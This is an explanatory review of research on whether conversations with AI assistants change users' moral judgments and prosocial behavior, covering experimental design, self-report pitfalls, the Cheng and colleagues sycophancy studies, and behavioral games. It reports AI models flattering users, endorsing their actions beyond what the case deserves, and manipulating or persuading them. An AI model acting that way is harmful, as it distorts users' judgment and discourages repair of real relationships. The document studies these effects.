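# Measuring how AI conversations change users' moral and prosocial dispositions

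## What counts as a change in moral or prosocial disposition

People now bring their quarrels, money worries and questions of conscience to AI assistants. These are chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. Most evaluations of these assistants score the replies, but a smaller line of research measures whether a conversation changes what users judge to be right, and whether it leaves them more or less ready to apologise, help, share or be honest. Psychologists call such acts prosocial, meaning that the person intends them to benefit others. The methods and their pitfalls come mostly from social psychology and research on political persuasion.

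### From the model's answer to the user's act

A man tells an AI assistant about a quarrel with his sister. He skipped her birthday dinner without telling her, she called him selfish, and he hung up on her. The assistant answers that he was looking after himself and that she overreacted. He may or may not call her the next day to apologise.

A researcher could measure four things here: the model's answer, the man's judgment (how far he thinks he was in the right), his intention (what he says straight after the chat about how likely he is to apologise) and his act (the phone call). The researcher can score the model's answer without meeting the man. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They calculated each model's "action endorsement rate", the share of approving replies among those that clearly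 approve or disapprove of what the user did. This rate measures only the model's output, so we can't infer anything about the man from it. Changes in his judgment, intention or act are downstream effects, provided that the conversation caused them. Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments in which flattering replies shifted judgments and intentions, though they observed no real apologies.

Changes in moral reasoning, intentions and behavior differ in size more than one might expect. Psychologists have long known of a "judgment-action gap". As *Embracing the Complexity of Moral Action* recounts, people who get better at moral reasoning are only slightly more likely to take the corresponding action. There is better data on how changes in intentions affect behavior. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that had succeeded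 in changing what people intended to do. Intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely people's scores spread), and behavior by 0.36 SD. The drop is proportionally larger for exercise. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, cite a pooled change of 0.45 SD in intentions but only 0.15 SD in physical activity. They also report 15 other experiments in which intentions barely changed (0.07 SD) but behavior changed by 0.20 SD. So a study that measures only intentions will usually overstate the effect on behavior, and will occasionally miss an effect.

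Some researchers think measuring intentions is good enough for many purposes. In *Reply to Dablander et al*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) defend a large test of climate messages that measured only intentions. They argue that interventions with bigger effects on intentions also tend to have bigger effects on behavior, so researchers can use intentions to choose which interventions deserve an expensive follow-up. That seems right for ranking interventions, but it is less helpful for finding out whether a particular assistant stops people apologising. Sinclair and colleagues also accept that the gap between intentions and behavior widens for difficult or risky actions, and ringing an angry sister is probably more like those than like recycling.

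Reported feelings can also change while behavior does not. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an assigned assistant for three weeks. Those with a flattering assistant ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those with a neutral one, but the two groups did not detectably differ in how much time they spent with other people.

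### Three tests for a disposition

A disposition is a tendency to judge or act in a certain way that holds across situations and over time, so a user who acts differently once after talking to an AI has not necessarily changed disposition. In *Character and Consistency*, the philosopher John Doris says that attributing a trait to someone means, among other things, that they are disposed to behave a certain way under certain eliciting conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) describes Doris's two requirements for a full-blown character trait, stability and consistency. Stability means that the behavior recurs when much the same situation recurs, and consistency means that it also occurs in quite different situations that call for the same trait.

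A measured change should therefore count as a change in disposition only if it persists, carries over to situations the conversation did not cover, and shows in the user's behavior.

Persistence matters partly because it affects behavior. Conner and Norman describe work in which intentions correlated with behavior at 0.60 among people whose intentions had stayed stable, but at only 0.27 among people whose intentions had wavered. If the man no longer feels wronged by Thursday, that feeling probably won't determine what he does at Christmas.

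Carry-over is the hardest test, and there is a real dispute about how often human character would pass it at all. Doris and another philosopher, Gilbert Harman, argued that most people lack broad traits such as compassion, because small features of a situation swing their behavior so much. In one experiment they relied on, participants heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70% went to help. Of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing, 7% did. Critics have questioned several of the classic studies, and security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts gives a kinder picture: somebody intervened in 90.9% of them. (On average about 16 bystanders were present, so most people still stood by.)

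Whoever is right in that dispute, a study of dispositions needs several different occasions, because one act on one occasion reflects the occasion at least as much as the person. Harman and Doris accepted narrow, "local" traits, and an assistant is perhaps most likely to produce a local change. The man might become slower to apologise within his family but remain just as honest at work. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argued in reply to Harman and Doris that people are consistent relative to their own outlook. This complicates the choice of occasions, because two situations that look alike to a researcher may not look alike to the people being studied.

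The behavior test requires an act that involves some sacrifice or has some consequence. Researchers usually have to rely on a proxy, such as a donation or a choice in a game, and treat it as a sign of the wider tendency.

An effect can fail all three tests and still matter. One missing apology can end a friendship, and people ask an assistant with hundreds of millions of users about a great many quarrels. Passing the tests also doesn't make a change bad. If the sister really was being unreasonable, a brother who stops apologising to her has not become a worse person. Someone has to decide which direction is worse, and that decision is a moral judgment rather than a measurement.

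### What an experiment estimates

"The conversation changed him" is a comparison between two versions of the same day. Write Y for the outcome, say his willingness to apologise on a scale from 1 to 7. Y(conversation) is the score he would give after talking to the assistant, and Y(comparison) is the score he would give after whatever the study offers in its place. The effect on him is

Y(conversation) − Y(comparison)

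and the effect on a group is the average of that difference over everyone in it. Social scientists call the two scores potential outcomes. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, lay out the difficulty: an observer can see one of them for any given person, never both. Once the man has had the conversation, his score without it is gone. Sometimes a guess will do. Nobody needs an experiment to know how a skydiver would have fared without the parachute. How a man would have felt about his sister had he not opened an app is a much worse guess.

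Random assignment gets around this by giving up on the individual. If a coin flip decides who talks to the assistant, the two groups will be alike on average in everything that came before the flip, including temper, guilt and how bad the quarrel was. The comparison group's average then stands in for what the conversation group would have scored, and

average Y in the conversation group − average Y in the comparison group

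is an unbiased estimate of the average effect. It remains an average. Zero could mean that the conversation did nothing, or that it made half the participants more conciliatory and the other half less.

Random assignment makes groups comparable less reliably if people later drop out at different rates. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, randomly assigned people to five versions of a chatbot. In one group, 16.1% left without giving the final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in another, so the people who remained in those two groups may no longer be alike.

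Studies use different scales, so researchers usually divide the difference between groups by the standard deviation (SD) of the outcome. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment, satisfaction with social life averaged 5.51 out of 7 with the flattering assistant and 5.70 with the neutral one, a difference of 0.19 points. On another measure, how much people preferred friends and family to the AI as a source of advice, the difference was 0.37 points. Both effects are about 0.2 SD, because the second difference is about twice as large and scores on that measure also vary about twice as much (an SD of roughly 2 points, against roughly 1). By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores are bell-shaped, an effect of 0.2 SD means that about 58% of one group score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

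### Why asking heavy users is not enough

People are bad at judging how something has changed them, so asking daily users of an assistant how it has changed them is unreliable, even though it would be far cheaper than running an experiment. Graham and Coppock tested this kind of question with Tony Cornish, a little-known Minnesota legislator whom a colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Among participants who read about the accusation, 87% of Democrats said it made them less likely to support him, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. In a separate experiment, other participants rated their support for him on a 7-point scale, and only a randomly chosen group read the accusation first. Reading it moved Democrats' support by 0.02 points, give or take about 0.6, and cut Republicans' support by 2.01 points.

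The self-reports were nearly the opposite of the experimental results. Graham and Coppock argue that people who are asked how their view changed report what their view is instead. Democrats had never liked Cornish and used the question to say so. The self-reported change had the opposite sign to the experimental result in 12 of 20 such comparisons, a count that the later *Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)* did not change. Asking people to imagine how they would have answered without the information did much better, with the wrong sign in 3 of 20, but that still measures what people believe the effect was. A user who is fond of a chatbot may well report that it has made him kinder.

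Measuring the same people twice avoids the faulty question, but it doesn't establish that chatbot use caused any change. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with artificial characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. It measured well-being rather than moral disposition, but its design is the obvious one to copy. Participants chose for themselves how much to use the service. Someone whose friendships are already thinning out may turn to a chatbot for that reason, so heavy use would correlate with a worse life even if the chatbot had no effect. Only 439 people (37.1%) completed the second survey. The study applies a statistical correction for dropout, which can help with bias from who left but not with bias from who chose to chat heavily.

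### Sycophancy, persuasion and manipulation

The assistant in the example was probably showing sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user more than the case deserves. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) does not require a factual error in its definition, and adds that warmth, empathy or agreement alone do not qualify. A sycophantic reply can even contradict the user. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, a user says he thinks he did something wrong, and the model flatters him by replying that he did what was right for him. They call this broader affirmation of a person's actions and self-image social sycophancy.

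The phrase "more than the case deserves" is the difficult part of the definition, because someone has to decide what the case deserves. Human readers could judge this. *THESIS-MoE* (2026) uses another method for multiple-choice questions. It tests the model with and without the user's stated belief, and counts an answer as sycophantic only if including the belief changes it. This is the same causal comparison as before, with the model in place of the participant. It works poorly for a quarrel, because the user's story is itself their opinion and can't simply be removed. A rough substitute would be to have the sister tell the story as the user and check whether the assistant sides with her too.

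Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any influence directed at changing what a person believes or does. For study design, it differs from sycophancy in the source of the direction. A persuader aims for a particular belief or action, whereas a sycophantic model pushes each user further in the direction that user already leaned.

Batista and Griffiths work this out mathematically. Imagine a perfectly rational user who holds a hypothesis h* and asks a chatbot for evidence. An honest chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, and over many exchanges the user closes in on the truth. A sycophantic one draws examples that would be likely if h* were true. The user takes them for independent evidence and grows steadily surer of h*. Averaged over all users, though, the expected belief after such an exchange equals the belief before it:

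average of p(h | old and new evidence) = p(h | old evidence)

Everyone becomes more confident, but the population as a whole learns nothing. In one experiment, 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule behind triples of numbers. With an unmodified chatbot, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the triples were drawn at random, regardless of the person's guess.

Sycophancy can change people's views without changing the average. If it strengthens the views of a policy's supporters and opponents equally, mean opinion stays the same, so a study has to record each person's initial position and measure confidence or extremity. The effect is easier to detect in quarrels, because almost everyone starts out on their own side, so a push toward "I was right" shifts the whole group in the same direction.

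A persuasion study instead assigns the chatbot a position and checks whether people move toward it. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, tried to study both influences together. Their 616 participants either had a spoken conversation of about ten minutes on feminism with OpenAI's GPT-4o or, in a control group, only recorded their own views. When the model was told to hold that feminism had gone too far, or that it had not gone far enough, it moved opinions toward that position. With no assigned position, it still moved them in the pro-feminist direction. Sycophancy was associated with how people experienced the conversation but not with opinion change. The null result for opinion change is weaker than it sounds, because the model was sycophantic in nearly every conversation, which leaves little to compare, and sycophancy was not randomly assigned.

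*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes manipulation from rational persuasion by how each works. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and lets the person weigh them, while manipulation deliberately bypasses or degrades the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Bypassing reason is hard to define. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) points out that guilt trips and nagging are standard examples of manipulation, yet the target usually notices them and keeps thinking throughout. The same examples are a problem for defining manipulation as hidden influence. Other accounts treat it as trickery or as pressure.

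A before-and-after score cannot show which of these happened, because an honest argument and a guilt trip might change the man's score equally. A study of manipulation therefore has to examine the conversation as well as the outcome. Akbulut and colleagues count manipulative cues in the model's replies, because they hold that an attempt wrongs the person even if it fails, and separately measure changes in belief and behavior. They need both measures because the frequency of the cues did not consistently predict whether people changed.

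## Asking people about judgments and intentions

Most evidence on how AI conversations affect people's moral views comes from asking them questions, usually within minutes of the conversation. These questions range from a single quarrel to a person's whole moral outlook. Researchers who ask questions that are too narrow or too broad can miss a real effect or mistake a passing reaction for a change of character.

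### What each instrument captures

The simplest instrument is a moral scenario, in which participants read a short story and rate how acceptable a character's action was. The most famous is the trolley problem, from the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson. In the "switch" version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the "bridge" version, the only way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

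People's ratings of moral scenarios shift easily, probably because few people have settled opinions about cases like the footbridge dilemma. The ratings are also weak evidence of anything beyond the case itself. *Robots in the moral loop*, a study of AI moral advisers with military cadets, used a single dilemma with one type of trade-off. It suggests repeating the advice across several dilemmas to find out whether people eventually internalise the adviser's moral orientation.

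Questionnaires about moral outlook are much broader. Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire in 2011 to describe lasting differences between people, such as those between liberals and conservatives. Respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations, such as whether someone suffered emotionally, are when they decide whether something is right or wrong. They also rate how far they agree with 15 statements. Researchers turn the answers into five scores, for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

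The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, which Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues published in 2018, has nine statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Five measure impartial beneficence, the view that we owe strangers as much help as we owe those close to us, even at great cost to ourselves. One of the five is about whether a person must give up a leg to save somebody else's life. The other four statements measure instrumental harm, the view that harming some people is right if it helps a greater number. The two scores are only weakly related among ordinary respondents, so a chatbot that makes people more willing to accept such harm hasn't necessarily made them more generous.

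Both questionnaires are built to register stable differences between people. When college students answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire twice, about five weeks apart, the two sets of scores correlated at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. That doesn't prove the questionnaire is blind to change, because a correlation reflects only whether people keep their places relative to each other. If a chatbot lowered everybody's care score by half a point, the correlation would still be perfect. Stability can even help. If r is the correlation between the first and second scores, and both sets of scores are equally spread out, then

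spread of individual changes = spread of scores × √(2(1 − r))

When scores before and after correlate at r = 0.8, the standard deviation of the changes is 0.63 times that of the scores. At r = 0.5, the two standard deviations are equal. A simple before-and-after comparison therefore needs 40% as many participants to detect the same average shift with the r = 0.8 questionnaire as with the r = 0.5 one.

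The shift in people's answers after one conversation will probably be tiny. The items are about life in general, and a conversation about a missed birthday dinner gives people little reason to reconsider how much loyalty matters. Participants may also remember their first answers and repeat them. A null result after a single chat is therefore to be expected, but a shift after months of use would be good evidence that the influence had spread beyond the topics people discussed.

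Cheng and colleagues asked narrow questions designed to detect change. Participants rated how right or wrong their own behavior had been in a particular conflict. They also rated three statements about repairing it, adapted from research on shame: that they should apologise, that they should do something to make things better, and that they should change certain aspects of themselves so that it would not happen again. The researchers averaged these three ratings into a score they call repair intention.

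All three statements are about what the person *should* do, not what he plans to do. A man can agree that he should apologize to his sister without intending to do it. The score is therefore closer to a moral judgment about oneself than to the intentions in the studies that Webb and Sheeran pooled, and it is probably less closely related to behavior than those intentions are.

### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

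*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) was the first well-known experiment of this kind to become available, and it used scenario ratings. Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the researchers began asking it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time and varying the wording. ChatGPT gave answers both for and against the sacrifice, and the researchers kept three of each.

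A week later they recruited 1,851 US residents online. Each participant read either the switch or the bridge dilemma with a screenshot of one of the six answers, attributed to either ChatGPT or an unnamed human "moral advisor", and then gave a judgment. The advice shifted judgments in both dilemmas and reversed the majority view in the bridge dilemma. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference, though the human advisor may have had somewhat more influence in the bridge dilemma (p = 0.054).

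Most participants did not notice the advice's influence, and 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it. But the judgments they said they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read, and in three of the four comparisons the difference was no smaller than in their actual judgments. Graham and Coppock had found that people can imagine fairly well how they would have answered without a piece of political news. Participants here could not do the same for their judgments, perhaps because they had no earlier opinion to remember. Only 67% thought that other people would have judged the same way without advice, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the other participants.

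These results come from only 767 people, or 41% of the sample. Krügel and colleagues had announced in advance that they would analyse only participants who could correctly identify both the adviser and the advice, so they did not pick the filter to suit the results. But participants answered those check questions after reading the advice. If people remember advice better when they agree with it, the filter would keep more of those who agreed and exaggerate the effect.

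Krügel and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT corrupts moral judgment. They reasoned that if its advice is close to random and people adopt it as their own view, their judgments become more random too, whichever answer to the trolley problem is correct. That argument fits the ChatGPT of December 2022. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* later found that the advice on the two dilemmas had become more utilitarian from one version to the next, which would push users in one direction instead of making their judgments more random. Sensitivity to wording persisted in other settings. In Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researcher Dana Calacci points to work in which changes of pronoun or tone reversed models' verdicts on everyday conflicts.

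### From imagined quarrels to real ones

Cheng and colleagues used the kinds of problems people actually bring to chatbots rather than trolley dilemmas. They took these from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong.

In study 2a, 804 American adults each imagined being the writer of one of four Reddit posts. One writer had told his family about his wife's pregnancy at his brother's house over Christmas, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Another, a 15-year-old girl, had told her mother over a birthday dinner that her aunt was the one who actually raised her. Reddit users had judged all four writers to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o's responses had sided with the writers.

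Each participant then read one AI reply. The flattering replies were GPT-4o's own and said the writer was not in the wrong. The researchers had GPT-4o write the critical replies in its usual style, following the Reddit critics' arguments. Half the participants read a reply in a warm, chatty tone, and half read one in a neutral tone. Participants then wrote their reaction and a message to the other person in the story, and answered the questions about rightness and repair as if they were the writer.

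Study 2b, with 801 participants, kept the neutral replies, all of which an AI had written. The researchers told some participants that the reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person.

Study 3 used real conflicts. Recruits saw four short examples, such as leaving a sibling off the guest list for a party, and only those who had been through something "very similar" could continue. The researchers turned away 881 of 1,713 people at this step. The final 800 participants each described their conflict to a version of GPT-4o and discussed it for eight turns. The researchers instructed the model to regard the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" in one group and as the opposite in the other. Both versions were polite and empathetic, and neither could suggest an apology unless the user asked about one.

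| | Study 2a (imagined) | Study 2b (imagined) | Study 3 (real conflict) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Effect of flattery on rightness (95% interval) | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Average rightness, critical → flattering | 3.3 → 5.3 | 3.6 → 5.1 | 4.1 → 5.1 |
| Effect of flattery on repair (95% interval) | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
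| Average repair, critical → flattering | 5.2 → 3.7 | 4.9 → 3.9 | 4.7 → 4.2 |

All scores use a 1-to-7 scale. The averages are estimated from the differences, percentage changes and regression results that Cheng and colleagues report. The width of the intervals in study 3 implies a medium effect on rightness (about 0.6 SD) and a small one on repair (about 0.26 SD).

A warm tone made no detectable difference to either outcome in study 2a. Cheng and colleagues infer that changing a model's style is unlikely to work as a remedy. The evidence for that is a bit thin, because the interval for repair includes the possibility that a warm tone strengthens flattery's effect by 0.65 points, about half the size of that effect. The label made no detectable difference in study 2b either, as in the trolley experiment. Participants thought better of a reply and rated its moral trustworthiness about a point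 higher when they believed a person had written it, but it did not influence them detectably more.

Participants also rated the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to come back with similar questions. So a company can't use satisfaction ratings to find out whether an assistant is good for people's judgment, since in these studies the replies that were worse for judgment got higher ratings.

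Of the measures in these studies, the messages to the other person come closest to an act. In an exploratory analysis, participants apologised or admitted fault in 75% of messages after the critical replies and 50% after the flattering ones. Accounts differ on which study these messages come from. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do*, and Michigan Public's *Sycophantic AI flatters and suggests you are not to blame* (2026) both place them in the live-chat study. The main *Science* article gives the percentages without naming a study, but it mentions a message to the other person only when describing the imagined dilemmas. The detailed methods in the earlier preprint also place the messages there, and the live-chat participants wrote only a reflection on the AI. The messages therefore most likely come from the imagined dilemmas. In that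 case the apologies were addressed to fictional people, and participants had been told to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong.

### Why real conflicts moved people less

The effect on rightness in study 3 was half the size of that in study 2a, and the effect on repair was little more than a third the size. The table shows that after flattery, people's average rating of their own rightness was 5.1 to 5.3 in all three studies. After criticism, it was 3.3 and 3.6 for the imagined dilemmas but 4.1 for their own. This suggests that the gap shrank mainly because people accepted criticism less readily when it was about something they had really done. That explanation is only tentative, because no group in any of the studies got a neutral reply or no reply.

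It would make sense, though. Someone reading about the Christmas pregnancy announcement knows only what is on the page, and the AI's reply is the only other opinion available. But a person who left his brother off a guest list knows the brother, remembers the argument and has probably already told friends the story. He also has a reputation to protect, at least in his own eyes.

The studies differed in other ways that could have had the same effect. The Reddit posts had clear verdicts against the writer, whereas Cheng and colleagues chose conflicts for study 3 in which reasonable arguments could support either side. The imagined-dilemma replies also gave a blunt verdict, and before rating anything, participants had to write a message defending or admitting what they had done. Putting a position in writing may well strengthen it. The real conflicts were in the past, so some participants may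 already have apologised, which would make it hard to say whether they should.

The type of conflict mattered at least as much as the model. In study 3, people who recalled excluding someone scored 0.67 points higher on repair than people who recalled meddling in someone else's business, a larger gap than the 0.49 points between the flattering and the critical model. The researchers balanced the types of conflict across participants, so this doesn't undermine the comparison between models, but a study that used different conflicts could easily get a different average.

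The smaller numbers are more relevant to real use, but even they come from a single conversation with a model that had fixed instructions to take one side.

### How far to trust the answers

Participants in these studies didn't have to apologize to anyone. If the effect shrank between intentions and behavior as much as it did in the experiments that Webb and Sheeran pooled, the 0.26 SD effect on repair would imply an effect of about 0.14 SD on actual apologies. That is a guess and may be too high, since participants answered questions about what people should do rather than what they themselves intended to do.

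Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. The imagined dilemmas seem especially prone to this. A participant reads that "you" are in the wrong, imagines being that person, and then says how right "you" were. A cooperative person might play the part as written. Participants have more reason to answer honestly about real conflicts, which could be another reason the effects were smaller there.

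Each participant saw only one kind of reply, which makes the purpose of the study harder to guess. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants called both kinds of AI objective at the same rate, and takes this as a sign that they couldn't tell when a model was being overly agreeable. If so, demand effects would be less of a worry. But the preprint counted only people who mentioned objectivity unprompted in their written reflections, which 7% did with the flattering model and 8% with the critical one. The more than 90% who didn't mention it may or may not have noticed when the model was too agreeable.

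Researchers can estimate how large demand effects could be by creating them on purpose. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) told some participants that the researchers expected high answers and others that they expected low ones. If participants told neither feel less pressure than both groups, their honest answers should lie between the two groups' answers. Across 11 standard tasks, the gap between the groups averaged 0.13 SD. If the gap were the same in study 3, and participants' ordinary answers fell midway between the two, demand could explain at most 0.13 SD of the difference between flattery and criticism. That is half the effect on repair but only about a fifth of the effect on rightness.

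The number used in that calculation comes from quite different tasks, many of them economic games. Stronger hints moved answers several times as much, and being asked to play a role is arguably a strong hint. However, Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, told participants in five political science experiments what the researchers hoped to find, and the results stayed the same. None of Cheng and colleagues' three studies included a group that was told this. Adding one would be easy and most useful for the repair score, where the effect is small enough for demand to matter.

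A newer problem is that an AI may be answering in the participant's place. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of online workers used a language model for a text-summarising task. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the attention checks used to catch careless or fake survey participants. Cheng and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online panel, and excluded people who failed an attention check (28 in study 2a and 32 in study 3). In the imagined dilemmas they also disabled copying and pasting, which prevents people from pasting in an AI's answer but doesn't stop a program that types.

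It is hard to predict whether the resulting error would make the effect look smaller or larger. Answers that ignore the AI's reply would dilute the effect, but answers from a language model posing as a participant might show the expected reaction to the reply, which would inflate the effect. Participants are probably more likely to use a language model for letters than for ratings, because letters take more effort to write.

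The samples also limit the findings. All participants lived in the US and spoke fluent English, and in study 2a roughly three-quarters were white. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the results probably reflect American norms. Cultures differ in how readily people apologise and what they admit by apologising, so the repair score may not mean the same thing elsewhere.

The effects held after adjusting for age, gender, personality, attitudes to AI and the type of conflict. Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. The data suggest that the effect isn't confined to an obviously vulnerable group, but a sample of 800 is small for detecting differences between subgroups. For example, the effect on rightness was stronger among people more enthusiastic about AI in study 2a, but not detectably so in study 3. Participants in study 2b who saw the adviser as more objective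 were also more affected by flattery. That could be because trust makes people easier to sway, or because people who already agreed with a reply thought it objective.

### Who decides which change is for the worse

The studies treat feeling less in the right and being readier to apologise as the better outcome. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford that sycophancy is making users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The ratings show that people who had a flattering conversation took their own side in one quarrel more than people who had a critical one. They don't quite measure self-centredness or dogmatism, and whether taking one's own side more is worse depends on who was right.

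For the imagined dilemmas, the researchers judged right and wrong by the verdict in each Reddit post's top-voted comment. That verdict reflects one community's norms and is based on one person's account of events. The researchers also picked posts on which GPT-4o disagreed with Reddit, which may have favored cases that are less clear-cut than the verdict suggests. In the story of the 15-year-old, her father and aunt both said she had done nothing wrong. A reader could reasonably think that she was unkind to her mother, or that a teenager is entitled to say who raised her.

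Study 3 has no independent verdict on the participants' conflicts, and the critical model condemned whatever they had done. Some of them must have behaved well, and for those people it was the critical model that distorted their judgment. In one of the screening examples, a partner was upset that the writer had gone to an ex's art show without mentioning it. The writer could have been thoughtless, or the partner could be controlling, in which case agreeing that "I should change certain aspects of myself" is a bad sign, even though it raises the repair score. People who have been mistreated often apologise too much already, and an assistant that made them less willing to apologise would look harmful on this scale.

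Simanaitis (2026), in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*, quotes a related criticism from a letter in *Science* by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University. Meng argues that online comments and expert responses may not capture how people treat each other in real life, where humans flatter too, and warns that a less sycophantic assistant might also seem less empathetic. Meng is mainly criticizing the comparison between models and humans, but the criticism applies equally to using a forum's verdict as the standard for a user's moral judgment.

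In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agree that any single human standard is imperfect, because the right one depends on whether people see the AI as an adviser, an assistant or a neutral outsider. They defend the judgments of people with no stake in the conflict as one reasonable standard, and report that their findings held when crowdworkers replaced the Reddit community as judges. They leave open whether people close to the user would judge differently.

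That check reasonably addresses the objection that Reddit is peculiar. It is less helpful for judging whether the effect is bad, since crowdworkers are also strangers who hear only one side. The statistical adjustments for personality and type of conflict don't help with that either, because they address only whether the effect is real.

The social psychologist Anat Perry, who wrote the accompanying commentary, *In defense of social friction* (2026), suggests a different standard. She told Scientific American that friction with other people is unpleasant but we learn from it, and that distorted feedback leaves us less able to handle real social situations. On this view, an assistant can do harm even when the user is right, by sparing them the effort of seeing the other side. Study 3 offers some support, since fewer than 10% of the flattering model's replies included an invitation to consider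 the other person's perspective, while the critical model's replies did so much more often. A study could measure this effect on users directly by asking them to explain the quarrel as the other person would and having independent readers rate the explanations.

Another option is to recruit people on both sides of the line. Some would bring conflicts in which they were clearly at fault, and others conflicts in which they were clearly mistreated. The outcome would then be a difference:

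average repair score of people at fault − average repair score of people mistreated

A good assistant would widen the gap between the two averages. A flattering assistant would lower both and a harsh one would raise both, so neither would do well just by shifting everyone in the same direction. Someone would still have to sort the conflicts into the two groups, preferably after hearing from both parties, and the ambiguous conflicts that Cheng and colleagues chose for study 3 would be the hardest to classify.

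## Observing what people do

A participant gives up nothing by agreeing that he should apologise. The proxies researchers use for behavior attach real consequences to a choice, usually financial ones. Most of these proxies predate chatbots, as do the arguments about what they measure.

### Games about sharing and cooperating

In the dictator game, one participant receives some money and decides how much to give to a stranger, who has no say. The score is the amount given. The details vary between studies. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave people $3 and doubled whatever they sent, with a 10% chance that it would be lost, so the stranger would receive $1.80 on average for every dollar sent.

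People who share money in an experiment may only be following a norm rather than acting out of generosity. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), an even split received the highest ratings for appropriateness, whether a person or a language model was dividing the money. When researchers hand people cash and ask about sharing it, they can probably guess what a decent person is supposed to do. If gifts shrink after a chatbot conversation, the conversation may have made people less generous or changed their idea of what is normal.

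The public goods game measures cooperation. In Conlon and Schwardmann's version, three players each decide how much to put into a common pot, and the researchers multiply the total by 1.2 and split it equally. Each dollar contributed returns 40 cents to every player, so a selfish player contributes nothing, yet all three do better if everybody contributes everything. The prisoner's dilemma has the same conflict, but with two players who each choose only whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, but both players earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

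Neither game's score measures what players expect of each other. Someone willing to do their share may hold back because they expect the others to hold back. Asking players to predict the others' choices helps with this problem. Confusion about the rules is harder to deal with. A chatbot that explains the arithmetic could lower contributions from people who had misread the rules, without making them care less about the other players.

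### Donations, petitions and paying to punish

In donation tasks, people give to a charity instead of a stranger, which is closer to ordinary life. Researchers record how much people give, or how many give anything. Someone who distrusts the charity will score zero however generous they are elsewhere, and the score doesn't show whether a donor gives less to other causes afterwards.

Signing a petition costs no money, so how much a signature shows depends on the procedure. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered a name and email address, agreed to receive updates from the organisation and clicked to sign. This is a much stricter test than asking whether people would sign. But a signature reflects a political opinion as well as a wish to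 help. One of the petitions opposed facial recognition, and someone who declined to sign it is not necessarily less prosocial than someone who signed.

Some tasks let people pay to reduce someone else's earnings. Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, gave 491 people in the UK 40p each. Every penny they spent destroyed 5p of another participant's £1 bonus, and nobody gained from it. The targets had earned their bonuses by counting emojis in a grid, some with an AI's help. On average, participants destroyed 36% of the earnings of people who had relied on the AI for every task.

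Niszczota and Grützner designed the task so that the main motive would be resentment of an undeserved bonus, which is a concern for fairness, although their paper's title calls the behavior antisocial. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, found a similar motive. Their participants paid to punish people who had acted selfishly and hardly punished those who had acted prosocially. They punished selfishness more when the person had been advised to be prosocial, and less when the person had been advised to be selfish. Punishment did not depend on whether the advice came from an AI or a human.

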